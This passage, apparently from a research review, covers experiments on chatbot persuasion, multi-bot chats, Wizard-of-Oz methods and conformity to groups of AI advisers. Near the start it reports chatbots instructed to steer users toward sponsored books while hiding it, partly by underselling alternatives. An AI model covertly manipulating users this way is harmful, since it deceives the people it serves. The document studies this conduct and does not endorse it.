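| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Using a chat window instead of a search page made little difference on its own to people's choices. Their choices shifted when the bot had instructions to persuade, and the shift was similar with all five models.

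The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower when the chatbot labelled sponsored products and participants were warned beforehand that it would promote some products, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the labels and warning may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people, which slightly weakens the comparison. Even if the reduction was 12 points, nearly half the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book, more than twice the 20% expected from random picking.

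Few people spotted the promotion, even though the word "Sponsored" was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants took the label as a fact about the book and didn't see the bot's enthusiasm as part of the advertising. The bots sometimes encouraged this by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. In Friestad and Wright's terms, participants who had learned of the commercial interest still did not recognise the enthusiasm as a persuasion tactic.

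Participants' choices at the end of the experiment support this reading. They could keep their book or take $1, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then explained the whole set-up and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups whose bot had tried to persuade them, including the group that had seen the labels throughout. People in that group seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

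Noticing the steering doesn't stop it from working either. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which a GPT-4 shopping assistant nudged people towards one of two products in an imaginary purchase. About 61% noticed the nudge. Reversing it changed the share choosing a given product by 45 percentage points among people who hadn't noticed it and by 30 points among those who had. People who notice may be more sceptical to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference to noticing.

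A partisan warning reduced a bot's effect by a quarter, while a "Sponsored" label reduced it very little. This may be because DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants already had an opinion, which the warning gave them a reason to defend, whereas someone browsing for a novel has no opinion to defend. A sponsored book can also be a good read, and someone getting it for free risks little by taking the bot's suggestion.

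### If the competitor were in the chat

All these experiments put one bot in front of each person, so what a rival would change is a matter of inference.

Adding a rival's bot would probably most change how the alternatives are described. In the book experiment, the same bot described every option, and it wrote on average 67 words more about a sponsored book than about another one. It also added caveats when it described the other books. Users chose a sponsored book more often when the bot gave more of these caveats, and when its descriptions of the alternatives were short and flat. Both habits predicted the choice better than any of the ways the bots praised the sponsored books, although the researchers did not vary them experimentally. A bot can't quietly undersell a competitor that has its own bot in the chat. If much of the 61.2% came from neglect of the alternatives, a rival bot should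 lower it, and by more than a label does, because it would present the user with an appealing alternative.

A rival would also make each bot's interest obvious. The Bayreuth investors couldn't tell which fund paid their bank, but the woman comparing tariffs knows which contract each supplier's bot is selling. The experiment with labelled books suggests that this knowledge will have little effect by itself. A rival could even point out the tactic as it happens, for example by replying that the Friday deadline comes round every week. That might give her the sort of information that the book buyers got only after the experiment.

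But such a warning would come from a competitor. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the researchers gave the warning, and ChatGPT had no chance to reply. The woman may suspect the second bot's motives for exposing the first, and early research on computers that criticise other computers suggests she may also like the second bot less. If each bot accuses the other, she might trust neither.

Suspicion doesn't help people choose between two sellers when it applies equally to both. Both charity bots asked for a donation, so their interests gave participants no reason to prefer either one. Participants could still compare the charities' reputations, and most chose UNICEF. The pilot can't confirm that reputation was the reason, but in a chat where every speaker is selling something, the better-known name may count for more than it would on its own.

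## One chatbot or several: trust, confusion and Wizard-of-Oz studies

A chat with rival bots has more speakers than a chat with one bot, and the speakers' interests conflict. To isolate the effect of the number of speakers, researchers have divided one service among several cooperating bots, as an electricity supplier might use separate bots for tariffs, meters and bills. When the help stayed the same, users trusted several bots no more than one and sometimes found them more confusing. The experiments in which several bots did much better changed more than the number of bots.

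### The hidden operator

Some of this evidence comes from Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden person writes the messages that participants believe come from a machine. The name comes from the story's wizard, who is really a man working controls behind a curtain. As Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On LLM Wizards*, the method lets designers see how people react to a technology before anyone has built it. For example, a team planning a chatbot that promotes electric cars can find out whether drivers resent it before paying for the software.

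The operator's job can be quite mechanical. *How do you Converse with an Analytical Chatbot* (2022) describes an experiment on bots that answer questions about data. The participant and the operator used laptops connected to the same workspace in Slack, a messaging app. The operator found the answer in the data program Tableau and typed a reply, following a template for that type of question. In the spoken versions, software read the reply aloud. Participants in those versions opened with a set greeting so the operator could tell a question from general chatter.

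Wizard-of-Oz studies suited the years before capable language models. Developers then wrote most chatbots' answers by hand, and the software often failed to recognise what a user was asking. A chat with several bots also needed a way to decide which bot should answer. A person could interpret the questions and choose the bot, so researchers could study how people respond to several bots without software errors affecting the results.

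Operators are slow, however. In everyday conversation people typically reply within about 200 milliseconds, according to *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026), a paper on operator-controlled robots. It cites an earlier comparison in which speakers took longer to change turns in Wizard-of-Oz dialogues than face to face. People expect longer gaps in a typed chat, but an operator playing three bots may need three times as long to answer as an operator playing one. Users might then be impatient because of the wait rather than the number of bots. Some research teams split the work among several operators, which costs more.

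The operator may also know what the researchers expect to find. An operator who expects three bots to confuse people might unknowingly write less clearly when playing three. Using templates and hiring an operator who doesn't know the hypothesis both limit this, but the operator still knows how many bots they are playing. The method also relies on deception. Participants may tell a supposed machine things they would not tell a stranger, so researchers normally explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

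The alternatives are to write a fixed script or to let a language model reply live.

| Who or what produces the messages | Control over the wording | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator | Fairly good, especially with templates | Copes with unexpected questions, but slowly | Depends on the operator |
| Fixed script | Complete | Low, because the user can't depart from the script | Exact |
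| Live language model | Partial, through the prompt | High, with fast replies to almost anything | Replies vary between runs, and companies withdraw old models |

In the charity pilot, for example, a script would have kept the two bots from asking for different sums.

Fang and colleagues tested whether a language model could take the operator's place. They had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and the user in 131 conversations, some of them about electric cars or donations to charity. The messages were polite and almost uniformly cheerful, but they grew more alike as the conversations went on, and some conversations went off topic. The researchers recommend simulating conversations this way before testing a bot with real participants. Newer models may repeat themselves less, but simulations would still be useful for rival bots, which could start to sound alike if they run on the same model.

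### Three guides to one city

Chaves and Gerosa (2018), in *Single or multiple conversational agents*, used hidden operators to compare one chatbot with several. Participants asked about visiting Natal, a city on the Brazilian coast. Some used a single chatbot, while others had separate ones for nature, culture and shopping. The researchers examined the conversations' content, how users expressed themselves and what they said about the experience afterwards.

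The structure of the conversations did not differ significantly between the two versions, but users who chatted with several bots reported more confusion and adopted strategies for organising whose turn it was to speak. People wrote the bots' messages, so the confusion more likely came from having to keep track of several speakers than from poor language software.

Researchers have drawn conflicting lessons from this experiment. Chaves and Gerosa concluded that designers may not need a "meta-chatbot", a single bot that speaks for the others, since people can hold a similar conversation with several. In *One Agent Too Many*, Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) cite it as a sign that people take in information best from a single source, even in text. Both readings go a little too far, because a non-significant difference doesn't establish that the two kinds of conversation are equivalent,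 and people who feel confused may still learn as much.

Clarke and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 19 people recruited through a computer science department. Participants used four voice assistants: Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant, SoundHound's Houndify and Ford's Adasa. In one version, they clicked on an assistant and asked it their question. In the other, the system sent the question to all four assistants and read out the reply whose meaning was closest to the question. Participants significantly preferred to let the system choose.

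Nobody in the group had heard of Adasa, and only one person knew Houndify, so participants often had to choose between assistants without knowing what they could do. Unusually, the experiment offered bots from competing companies side by side, but only one answered at a time and none was trying to win a customer. It mostly shows that people dislike having to work out which bot to ask. In a shared chat where every relevant bot replies, users don't have to choose, but they have more to read.

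### CommunityBots

In *CommunityBots*, Jiang, Rashik and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran a Wizard-of-Oz study and then built a working system to interview the public about how the Covid-19 pandemic had changed their lives. They first had 18 students try versions with three, four and five bots, in varying order. Each version had 60 questions, so each student answered 180.

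Eight students preferred three bots, one preferred four and one preferred five. Six had no preference and two disliked all the versions. One student found five bots "the most overwhelming", and another thought the larger groups dragged the conversation out, although the number of questions was the same. The students did not try one or two bots, so the result only suggests that three is better than four or five.

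The finished system had a household bot, a work bot and a healthcare bot, and only one asked questions at a time. The system changed the subject when a user typed "Skip this topic" or seemed unwilling to go on. To detect unwillingness, the software compared each reply with stored examples of reluctant replies. It also moved on after three replies that were shorter than the user's answer to the first question on the topic. When a bot ran out of topics, it handed the user over to the next bot. Each bot had its own colour, and the inactive bots had their eyes closed.

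The researchers then randomly assigned online workers in the United States to CommunityBots or to a single bot with the same questions. They analysed the answers of 96 people, 48 in each group.

| | One bot | CommunityBots |
|---|---|---|
| Called the conversation engaging or very engaging | 66% | 81% |
| Became impatient midway | 35% | 13% |
| Showed no sign of irritation or confusion in their messages | 33% | 73% |
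| Share of open answers that were specific | 87% | 93% |
| Gave more than a bare answer to a closed question | 25% of the time | 45% of the time |

All these differences were statistically significant, but people who talked to three bots were not significantly more satisfied overall and did not write significantly longer answers to open questions. More than half of those who talked to the single bot found the conversation long or too long, compared with 6% of the CommunityBots group.

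These results seem to contradict the confusion that Chaves and Gerosa found. But the single bot lacked the mechanism for switching topics, so the groups differed in more than the number of bots. The largest gaps were in boredom and impatience, as one would expect if only one group's system could detect when people were fed up with a topic. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and education and concluded that the chatbot settings caused the differences. The adjustment accounts for some differences between the people in the two groups, but it can't separate the effect of the extra bots from the effect of topic switching. A third group, with one bot that could change topics, would have allowed the study to separate them.

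CommunityBots shows that several bots need not be confusing. Of the 48 users, 46 said they could always tell the bots apart, and 79% found the handovers clear or very clear. When asked how they knew which bot was talking, they most often mentioned colour. However, the bots never competed for attention, unlike the charity bots, whose simultaneous replies overwhelmed one participant. The researchers measured how well people answered questions but did not ask whether they trusted the bots, so the experiment has little bearing on persuasion.

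One participant wondered whether "an actual person" was typing behind the bots, though by that stage there was no hidden operator. Participants may therefore suspect a human operator even when there is none, and researchers who study trust in machines could usefully ask them about it.

### The same advice under one name or four

*Different but Equal* (Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues, 2018), from a research group at IBM in Brazil, came closer to changing only the number of speakers. It used an investment adviser called finch. Three of finch's bots specialised in low-risk products: savings accounts, treasury bonds and CDBs, which are certificates of deposit issued by Brazilian banks. A fourth, InvestmentGuru, moderated the chat and summed up. The single-bot version used the same underlying system but showed every message under InvestmentGuru's name. Users of the four-bot version could also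 address a bot directly by typing @ and its name.

Participants imagined that they had won a month's salary and wanted to invest it for two years. Of the 69 who finished, 33 had one chatbot adviser and 36 had four. Their final product choices did not differ significantly between the groups. When the system recommended a product, 82% of those with one chatbot and 86% of those with four chose in line with the advice, so reliance was similar too.

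Trust was also similar. Seventeen people in each group agreed at least partly that they would trust the system to make a decision, which is 52% of the single-bot group and 47% of the four-bot group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 28 percentage points lower with four bots to about 19 points higher. There was no sign that splitting the adviser changed trust, but with groups this small the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

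People did ask different questions. In the conversations analysed, an average of 47% of users' messages to the four bots were about the three products, compared with 36% of messages to the single bot. Users of the single bot asked more about other investments and general finance, much of which finch couldn't help with. Users seem to have treated the specialists' names as a list of what the system knew. One participant said she hadn't thought to ask about other investments because there were only three gurus. The evidence for this shift is fairly weak because it comes from 41 conversations and one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the expected direction. With a two-tailed test, the difference in questions about the three products would have fallen just short of significance.

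In a follow-up, 16 people tried both versions in a laboratory. Most thought the two were equally knowledgeable, but 12 would recommend the single bot to a friend, often because it was simpler and more direct. The other four preferred the team, and one of them thought it gave more detail. Some participants had used single chatbots before, so familiarity may have favoured the single bot.

Users of the single bot also seemed to expect a recommendation more often, while users of the team more often compared the products themselves. If this holds for rival bots, the woman choosing an electricity supplier may do more of her own thinking when two suppliers' bots are in the chat than when one assistant reports both offers. But this observation comes from one researcher's analysis of 16 people.

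The finch bots also did not contest unfavourable comparisons. In a published exchange, a user asks what 5,000 reais would become after two years. The CDB and treasury bots each answer 5,700 to 5,800, and the savings bot answers 5,500 to 5,600. The moderator, InvestmentGuru, then says that the other two products yield more, and the savings bot does not defend its product. A bank's savings bot competing for the deposit would probably have mentioned that savers can withdraw their money at any time. The similar levels of trust therefore come from a chat in which no bot disputed anything and a moderator summed up.

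### Why a department is not a specialism

People tend to credit a speaker with more expertise when the speaker has a narrow role, a tendency called perceived specialisation. A brain surgeon, for example, sounds more expert on brains than a general practitioner. If this extends to chatbots, a shop could make its advice more credible by assigning each type of product to a different bot.

An online experiment from 2022 tested this with a mock shop inside Facebook Messenger. Undergraduates at a large Asian university watched a video, just over six minutes long, of a customer looking for a laptop, a fitness tracker and a portable air cooler, and imagined being that customer. Each participant saw one of two versions, which gave the same product information. In one, a bot called Lydia recommended all three products. In the other, Lydia acted as a storefront manager and introduced Chloe for electronics,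 Eva for health products and Jenny for home appliances.

The 154 participants whose answers counted trusted the shop's ability less when it used several specialist bots instead of one, and the number of bots explained about 11% of the variation in that rating. They also thought the shop with several bots was somewhat less honest and less concerned for their interests, but those two differences narrowly missed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were testing three kinds of trust at once. Participants also found that shop less warm and human.

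The 71 men rated the single bot as more competent than the team, and they were more willing to buy from the shop when it had one bot. A statistical analysis suggested that they were more willing to buy because the single bot seemed more competent. The researchers reported neither difference among women.

It would be unwise to design a chat around this difference between men and women, because three experiments have produced three different patterns. In an earlier experiment with voice assistants, women preferred one consistent voice and men preferred several. In another, with animated advisers on a shopping site, both sexes responded well to several advisers, women more so. The 2022 paper describes the findings as conflicting.

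They suggest that the specialists failed to seem expert because of how they introduced themselves. Each called itself an adviser "dedicated to" a product category, which tells a customer the bot's department but not its expertise. In the earlier shopping-site experiments, where several advisers did gain credibility, an adviser might introduce herself as "your camera product specialist". Without such a label, the men may have taken Chloe for a novice who could only handle laptops, and Lydia for an experienced assistant who knew the whole shop.

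This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no version had labelled specialists. The finch results complicate it, because users found the team of bots no more knowledgeable than the single adviser, even though the team's bots had "Guru" in their names and introduced themselves as experts. One reason may be that the single adviser was called InvestmentGuru, so both versions claimed expertise. Users also rated the system as a whole rather than each bot. A proper test would have to vary the labels and the number of bots separately and have people rate each bot on its own subject.

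Customers may also have had little reason to believe that the bots were specialists. All four represented the same shop, and nothing suggested that Chloe had information that Lydia lacked. Specialisation is more believable with rival bots, even if nobody calls them specialists, because it is easy to see why a supplier's bot would have better information about that supplier's tariffs than about a competitor's.

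The experiment probably understates how confusing several bots can be. The researchers excluded people who afterwards gave the wrong number of bots or products, or who did not stay for the whole video. This is a common way to remove inattentive participants, but it would also have removed anyone who had lost track of the number of bots. On the other hand, participants only watched a conversation, whereas people who can ask Chloe a follow-up question may soon discover that she can tell them a lot about laptops.

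### A large effect from a different comparison

In contrast to these modest or negative results, a recent system for construction workers beat a single chatbot by a wide margin. In *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System*, Yang, Tian and Zhang (2025) built a group chat with three bots running live on GPT-4o: a safety specialist, a human resources adviser and a fellow worker. The bots could read the whole conversation, decide whether a message concerned them, and support or contradict each other.

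Twelve people tried both this system and a single chatbot, in random order. Each played a worker in difficulty, such as a carpenter under pressure to return to work too soon after a fall. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the group chat scored 84.6 and the single bot 71.9. People also rated the group chat higher for how connected they felt (3.83 versus 2.08) and how human the system seemed (3.33 versus 1.42). Eleven of the twelve preferred the group chat.

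The single bot ran on the same model in the same interface, but it was an ordinary chatbot with no assigned character and no reference documents. Each bot in the group had a role, a personality and a goal, and could look up material such as safety regulations or guidance on peer support. The fellow worker was meant to offer empathy. Unsurprisingly, people felt more connected to the system that included this sympathetic colleague than to the plain chatbot, though a single bot playing that role might have had much the same effect.

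Participants' comments suggest the same causes. One complained that the single bot's response was "too general", and another that it analysed the problem without offering support. Both faults could come from a bare prompt. Some comments, however, were about the format. One person said they could take in the group's answers quickly, but that the single bot's long list took more effort to follow. Dividing an answer among speakers may sometimes make it easier to read, at least when each speaker covers a separate part.

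Yang and colleagues report a 60% improvement in "social presence and trust", but this figure combines three questions about whether the system seemed human, whether its advice was practical and whether people would use it again. None directly measures whether users would depend on the system. A fair test of the effect of the number of bots would compare the three bots with a single bot given all the documents and their combined instructions. Ideally, the participants would be construction workers, whom the researchers plan to recruit.

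### What language models have changed

Language models have removed some of the problems in the older experiments. About 12% of the messages that the IBM researchers coded dealt with a breakdown in the conversation, such as finch failing to answer a question. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that such failures, common in both versions, may have hidden other difficulties of talking to four bots. A current model would understand most of those questions, so the gap between one bot and several could be larger than in 2018 because the bots' mistakes would no longer hide it.

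The technical case for splitting a service has also weakened. Jiang and colleagues gave each bot its own subject partly because single chatbots then handled conversations on many topics poorly. One language model can now discuss housing, work and health without passing the user to another bot. It can also detect that a user is bored without counting the words in their replies. In finch, one participant disliked having to type @ to reach a bot, whereas the bots in the construction system automatically identified which of them a message was for.

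Better models do less to reduce the demands on users' attention, because users still have to remember which speaker said what, decide whom to ask next and fit the answers together. Chaves and Gerosa's users were confused even though people wrote the messages, and the students who watched the shopping video trusted the shop with several bots less even though its script contained no misunderstandings. More fluent bots would not have helped either group much, and might have made things worse by writing more. Practice could help, since people have long coped with group chats among friends. Clear colours and having one speaker at a time also seem to have worked well in CommunityBots.

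When bots cooperate, a designer can usually avoid the burden by merging them, and the user loses little. The woman comparing electricity suppliers would lose more, because a merged recommendation could hide a disagreement about which supplier was cheaper. Two bots would take more of her attention, but their disagreement could give her a reason to check the figures.

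## How many bots agree: group pressure, dissent and reliance

In experiments, three bots making the same case changed people's opinions more than one bot did, but five had no more effect than three. A single dissenting bot often made people less likely to follow the rest. Whether it is sensible to follow a group of bots depends largely on how independent they are of one another.

None of these experiments used bots from rival organisations trying to win a customer. The results show how the number of agreeing bots affects people when the bots have no stake in the answer and aren't selling anything.

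### Majorities of people

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch published the best-known experiment on group pressure. Each volunteer joined a group for what looked like an eyesight test, in which everyone said aloud which of several lines matched another in length. The other members were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, yet volunteers gave the group's wrong answer in about a third of those rounds.

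Asch also varied the size of the group. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that volunteers gave the wrong answer 2.8% of the time against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, and that larger groups had no greater effect. Unanimity mattered even more. When one other person gave the right answer, conformity fell from about 32% to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a paper on conformity among language models. The basic effect also appeared in a 2019 repetition in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where 59% of 76 political science students conformed at least once, according to *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*.

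Conformity also depends on who is in the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes a 1990 conformity experiment in which people conformed 58% of the time when the others belonged to their own group and 8% when the others belonged to a different one. If this carries over to bots, five bots from a political party that the user dislikes may have little more influence than one.

Asch's volunteers could see the right answer for themselves, so the group had almost no information to offer them, and the pressure to agree was presumably mostly normative. Someone asking chatbots about electricity tariffs usually doesn't know the answer, so they have a better reason to listen to a majority than Asch's volunteers did.

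Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty studied a situation closer to that one in 1981. They gave people the same arguments from either one speaker or three. Good arguments were more persuasive coming from three speakers, but weak arguments were less persuasive. They proposed that listeners start thinking afresh each time a new person speaks, which helps a strong case and exposes a weak one. In a later experiment, the three speakers lost their advantage when listeners learned that the speakers had formed their opinions together on a committee.

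By this logic, a supplier would do better with three bots explaining a cheap tariff but only one explaining an expensive tariff. But three bots are also likely to repeat the same claims. In *Repetition, not number of sources*, Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a misleading claim when it was repeated, and that the number of sources made no difference. A fair test of the number of bots therefore has to keep the amount of repetition the same.

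### AI opinions in place of human ones

*Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026) is the most direct comparison between a human group and an AI group. In the study, 354 adults in South Korea made eight judgements, such as how many blue shapes a picture contained or how fast-paced an artwork seemed. They then saw four opinions, which were always similar to one another, and could revise their answer. Everyone saw the same opinions, but half the participants saw them next to ordinary Korean names and half next to the names and logos of four well-known AI services.

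The researchers scored conformity by how much closer a participant moved to the average of the four opinions:

(distance before − distance after) ÷ (distance before + distance after)

Someone who started 4 points from the average and finished 2 points from it would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. A score of 0 means the person got no closer to the average, and a score of 1 means they landed exactly on it.

People conformed slightly more to the AI services than to the named humans, by 0.05 on this scale (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). In further analysis, the gap was clear only for counting shapes, a task where people may reasonably expect software to do well. The AI services were also famous brands, while the humans were strangers with an icon, so familiarity could explain some of the difference.

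People who reported more loneliness or social exclusion conformed less to the AI services, but they conformed to the humans as much as other participants did. Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest that people treat AI opinions more as information than as a chance to belong. However, participants saw a static list and couldn't talk to anyone, so neither group had much opportunity to make them feel left out.

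An experiment at the Russian bank Sberbank used more social pressure. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants answered in a video call with six other people, who worked for the researchers and mostly gave answers that the researchers expected participants to reject. Others heard the same answers from a single AI voice, which was really recordings played by a hidden operator. For some people in this second group, the voice also gave a short philosophical reason.

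The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six humans did, while the AI that gave bare answers had clearly less influence. But people who went along with the human group mostly did so only in public. Participants said each answer aloud and also wrote one on a private form, and the two differed 56% of the time with the human group but less than 3% of the time with the AI voice. One participant who heard the bare answers explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

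This is good evidence that one AI causes much less public conformity than six people. It doesn't show whether six AIs would cause more, because no participant met more than one AI. Venerina and colleagues believe the AI's reasons changed people's minds more deeply than the crowd did, but they did not check whether the new opinions lasted beyond the session.

People may also resist an AI because it is an AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents worked towards a shared way of describing things. In two of the three types of group, participants were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AIs. Together, these experiments don't establish whether people generally conform more to AIs or to humans. That seems to depend on the task and on how the AI presents its opinion.

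### One, three or five bots with the same arguments

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a united group of bots in a real chat. They randomly assigned 93 people to talk with one, three or five bots about whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. The bots agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

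The researchers wrote the arguments in advance. A single bot gave all of them in order, while three or five bots took turns giving the same ones. Adding bots therefore added no arguments, and repetition could not explain much of any difference. GPT-4 added only short reactions, such as summarising or asking about what the participant had just written. A separate host bot introduced the topics and decided who spoke next.

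Before and after the chats, participants answered five questions on each topic on a scale from 1 to 6. The opinion-change score is the difference between the two averages, arranged so that a positive number always means movement towards the bots:

- If the bots supported the statement, the score is the later rating minus the earlier one.
- If the bots opposed the statement, the score is the earlier rating minus the later one.

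For example, someone who rated self-driving cars at 4.4 before talking to bots that opposed them, and at 4.0 afterwards, would score +0.4.

When the bots disagreed with the participant, the average score was 0.509 with three bots and −0.161 with one. The difference of 0.67 is about an eighth of the scale's range. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.2 to 1.1, so the true effect could be small or quite large. Five bots did not move opinions significantly further than one did.

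The single bot persuaded practically nobody, and its score of −0.161 is well within what chance could produce if it had no effect. By contrast, the AI in the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people by nearly 14 points out of 100 on its own, using long replies written for each person. Song and colleagues' result therefore shows that extra speakers can help a weak script. It is less clear that two more speakers would add much to a bot that is already persuasive.

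The effect on opinions also appeared on only one of the two topics. On video games, opinions moved 0.327 towards the bots' position when there were three bots and 0.219 away from it when there was one. On self-driving cars, the number of bots made no detectable difference (p = 0.92). Perhaps people had firmer views about cars or the scripted arguments were weaker, but we can't tell which from this experiment. With about 30 people in each group, the difference between topics could also be due to chance.

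When the bots agreed with participants, participants' opinions moved further from the middle of the scale, by 0.58 points with five bots, 0.25 with one and 0.13 with three. The one-bot result did not differ significantly from either of the others, so there was no steady increase with the number of bots.

### Pressure without more evidence

Song and colleagues also asked participants why the bots had influenced them. The questions on normative influence included how far people had felt obliged to agree with the bots. When the bots disagreed with them, people rated normative influence at 2.94 out of 7 with one bot, 3.85 with three and 3.75 with five. The ratings with three and five bots were both significantly higher than with one. Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly.

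The researchers conclude that several bots create social pressure but do not make an opinion seem more accurate. They suggest that people see the bots as one system repeating itself. That would be sensible, since all the bots used the same script.

But their measure of informational influence was not very precise. One of its statements was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)". People could agree with that because the bots had good arguments, because there were several of them or because it was awkward to object, whether or not they saw the bots' agreement as evidence. Answers to another question fit the researchers' conclusion better. When the bots disagreed with them, 32% of people with one bot found the arguments accurate and convincing, compared with 27% with three and 36% with five.

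Most participants did not report feeling pressure to agree with the bots. In written answers, 3% (one person) reported it with one bot, 12% (four people) with three and 20% (six people) with five. Even the difference between one bot and five narrowly missed statistical significance on an exact test (p = 0.053).

The host bot may have caused some of this pressure by announcing, after the others had spoken, that they all agreed. One participant said the announcement briefly made them feel like an outsider, and another felt like "kind of the odd one out". A third compared the five bots to a high school clique. The group with one bot could not get such an announcement, so the experiment varied both the number of bots and whether participants were told that the bots agreed. A chat without a host might produce less pressure, because users would have to notice the agreement themselves.

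Oddly, five bots created as much pressure as three but did not significantly change opinions. The researchers attribute this to reactance, people's tendency to resist persuasion when it seems to threaten their freedom to decide. Five bots in a row telling someone they are wrong may feel like bullying, and the person may hold on to their opinion to show independence.

Reactance is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not measure it, and some of the results fit it poorly. People felt no more normative pressure from five bots than from three, so it is unclear why only five would provoke resistance. The share of people who said the disagreeing bots had changed their opinion at least somewhat also rose, from 18% with one bot to 29% with three and 37% with five. If five bots persuaded some people and annoyed others, the opposing shifts could cancel out in the average. A larger experiment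 could test this by asking participants whether they felt annoyed or manipulated and checking whether those who did moved away from the bots' position.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Song and colleagues' bots always agreed with one another, but Lee and Lee (2026) let some bots dissent in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*. They had 127 people in the UK and the US chat with three GPT-4o bots, once about a factual statement and once about a question of values. For some participants, all three bots argued against their view throughout, while for others, one bot argued against it and two supported it. In a third version, bots changed sides during the chat. Participants reported their opinion and their confidence at the start and after each of four rounds.

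On factual questions, opinions changed most and fastest when all three bots disagreed with the participant, and least when only one did. People who faced three opposing bots also became more confident midway than people who faced one. On questions of value, the arrangement of the bots made little difference.

The largest differences in these results were in how far opinions moved in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the bots. The arrangements also differed in what participants read, because two supportive bots supply arguments for the participant's own side. A lone opponent may therefore have been less effective either because no other bot agreed with it or because the other two countered its arguments.

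*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* analyses written comments in which several participants judged whether the bots seemed independent. When the bots sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their original view. This fits the idea of reactance, but the evidence is self-reported. Some participants dismissed the two supportive bots as "yes-men" and took the single opponent more seriously because it seemed independent.

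A company that fills a chat with its own bots, all agreeing with each other, could therefore make them all less credible. A rival's bot might seem more independent simply because it disagrees, even though the rival has just as much to sell.

### Better answers from three advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used questions with known answers, which made it possible to measure whether people followed the AIs at the right times. That is hard to judge when someone changes their mind about self-driving cars. Each of the 348 participants in Japan made 50 predictions of one type, guessing from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

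Participants gave their own answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs in turn, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o turned its reasons into a few sentences. Participants had to identify the facts that each AI had relied on, which made it harder to skip the advice. The setup was quite different from a shared chat, because participants couldn't ask questions and the AIs did not respond to one another.

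On their own, participants were right about 64% of the time. The effect of the number of AIs depended on the task:

- **Income:** people were right 70.6% of the time with one AI and 73.7% with three, a significant difference. Five AIs were not significantly better than one.
- **Dating:** the median was about 64% with one AI and 68% with three, which was also significant. The gain with five fell just short of significance (p = 0.064).
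- **Reoffending:** the number of AIs made no significant difference.

Three advisers were therefore a modest improvement in two of the three tasks. Asch's experiment and Song and colleagues' experiment also found a strong effect with three speakers and no further increase with more, but this doesn't establish three as a general threshold. Asch counted wrong answers, Song and colleagues measured changes of opinion, and Tsuchiya and Baba measured accuracy. Each of these could level off at three for a different reason.

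### What one dissenter changes

Participants followed the three AIs much more often when all three agreed. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AIs' answer, or from the majority answer when the AIs split two to one. It shows how often participants adopted the AIs' answer when it was correct, and how often they kept their own correct answer when the AIs were wrong.

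| Task | Adopted correct advice: all three agreed | Adopted correct advice: one dissented | Kept own correct answer: all three agreed | Kept own correct answer: one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, people whose initial answer was right gave it up about four times out of five when all three AIs were wrong, but only two times out of five when one AI dissented. As in Asch's experiment, a single ally made it much easier to hold out against the rest.

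However, the dissenter also made people ignore good advice. In the income task, people accepted 90% of the correct advice when the panel was unanimous, but less than half when there was a dissenter. Across all the income cases where people first disagreed with the AIs, their final answers were right 57% of the time with a unanimous panel and 51% with a split one. The other two tasks showed no significant difference.

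Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose when the AIs would disagree. The AIs disagreed more often on unusual or difficult profiles, so some of the difference between the columns may come from the profiles. A stricter test would show the same profile to two groups of people, one with a dissenting AI and one without.

A single dissenter did less to prevent improvement when there were five AIs. Participants' answers improved in all three tasks when the AIs split four to one, but did not improve significantly in any task when they split three to two. In the three-to-two split, people whose first answer differed from the majority's switched to it 21% to 30% of the time, compared with 65% to 88% when all five agreed. Their confidence also fell below its level before they read any advice in the income and reoffending tasks.

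The researchers attribute this to confusion. Participants had to read five explanations, three pointing one way and two the other, and decide which were better. If they gave up, they kept their original answer but doubted it more. The advice came one piece at a time, so participants seem to have struggled with the disagreement itself, not only with the amount of text.

### How much agreement is worth

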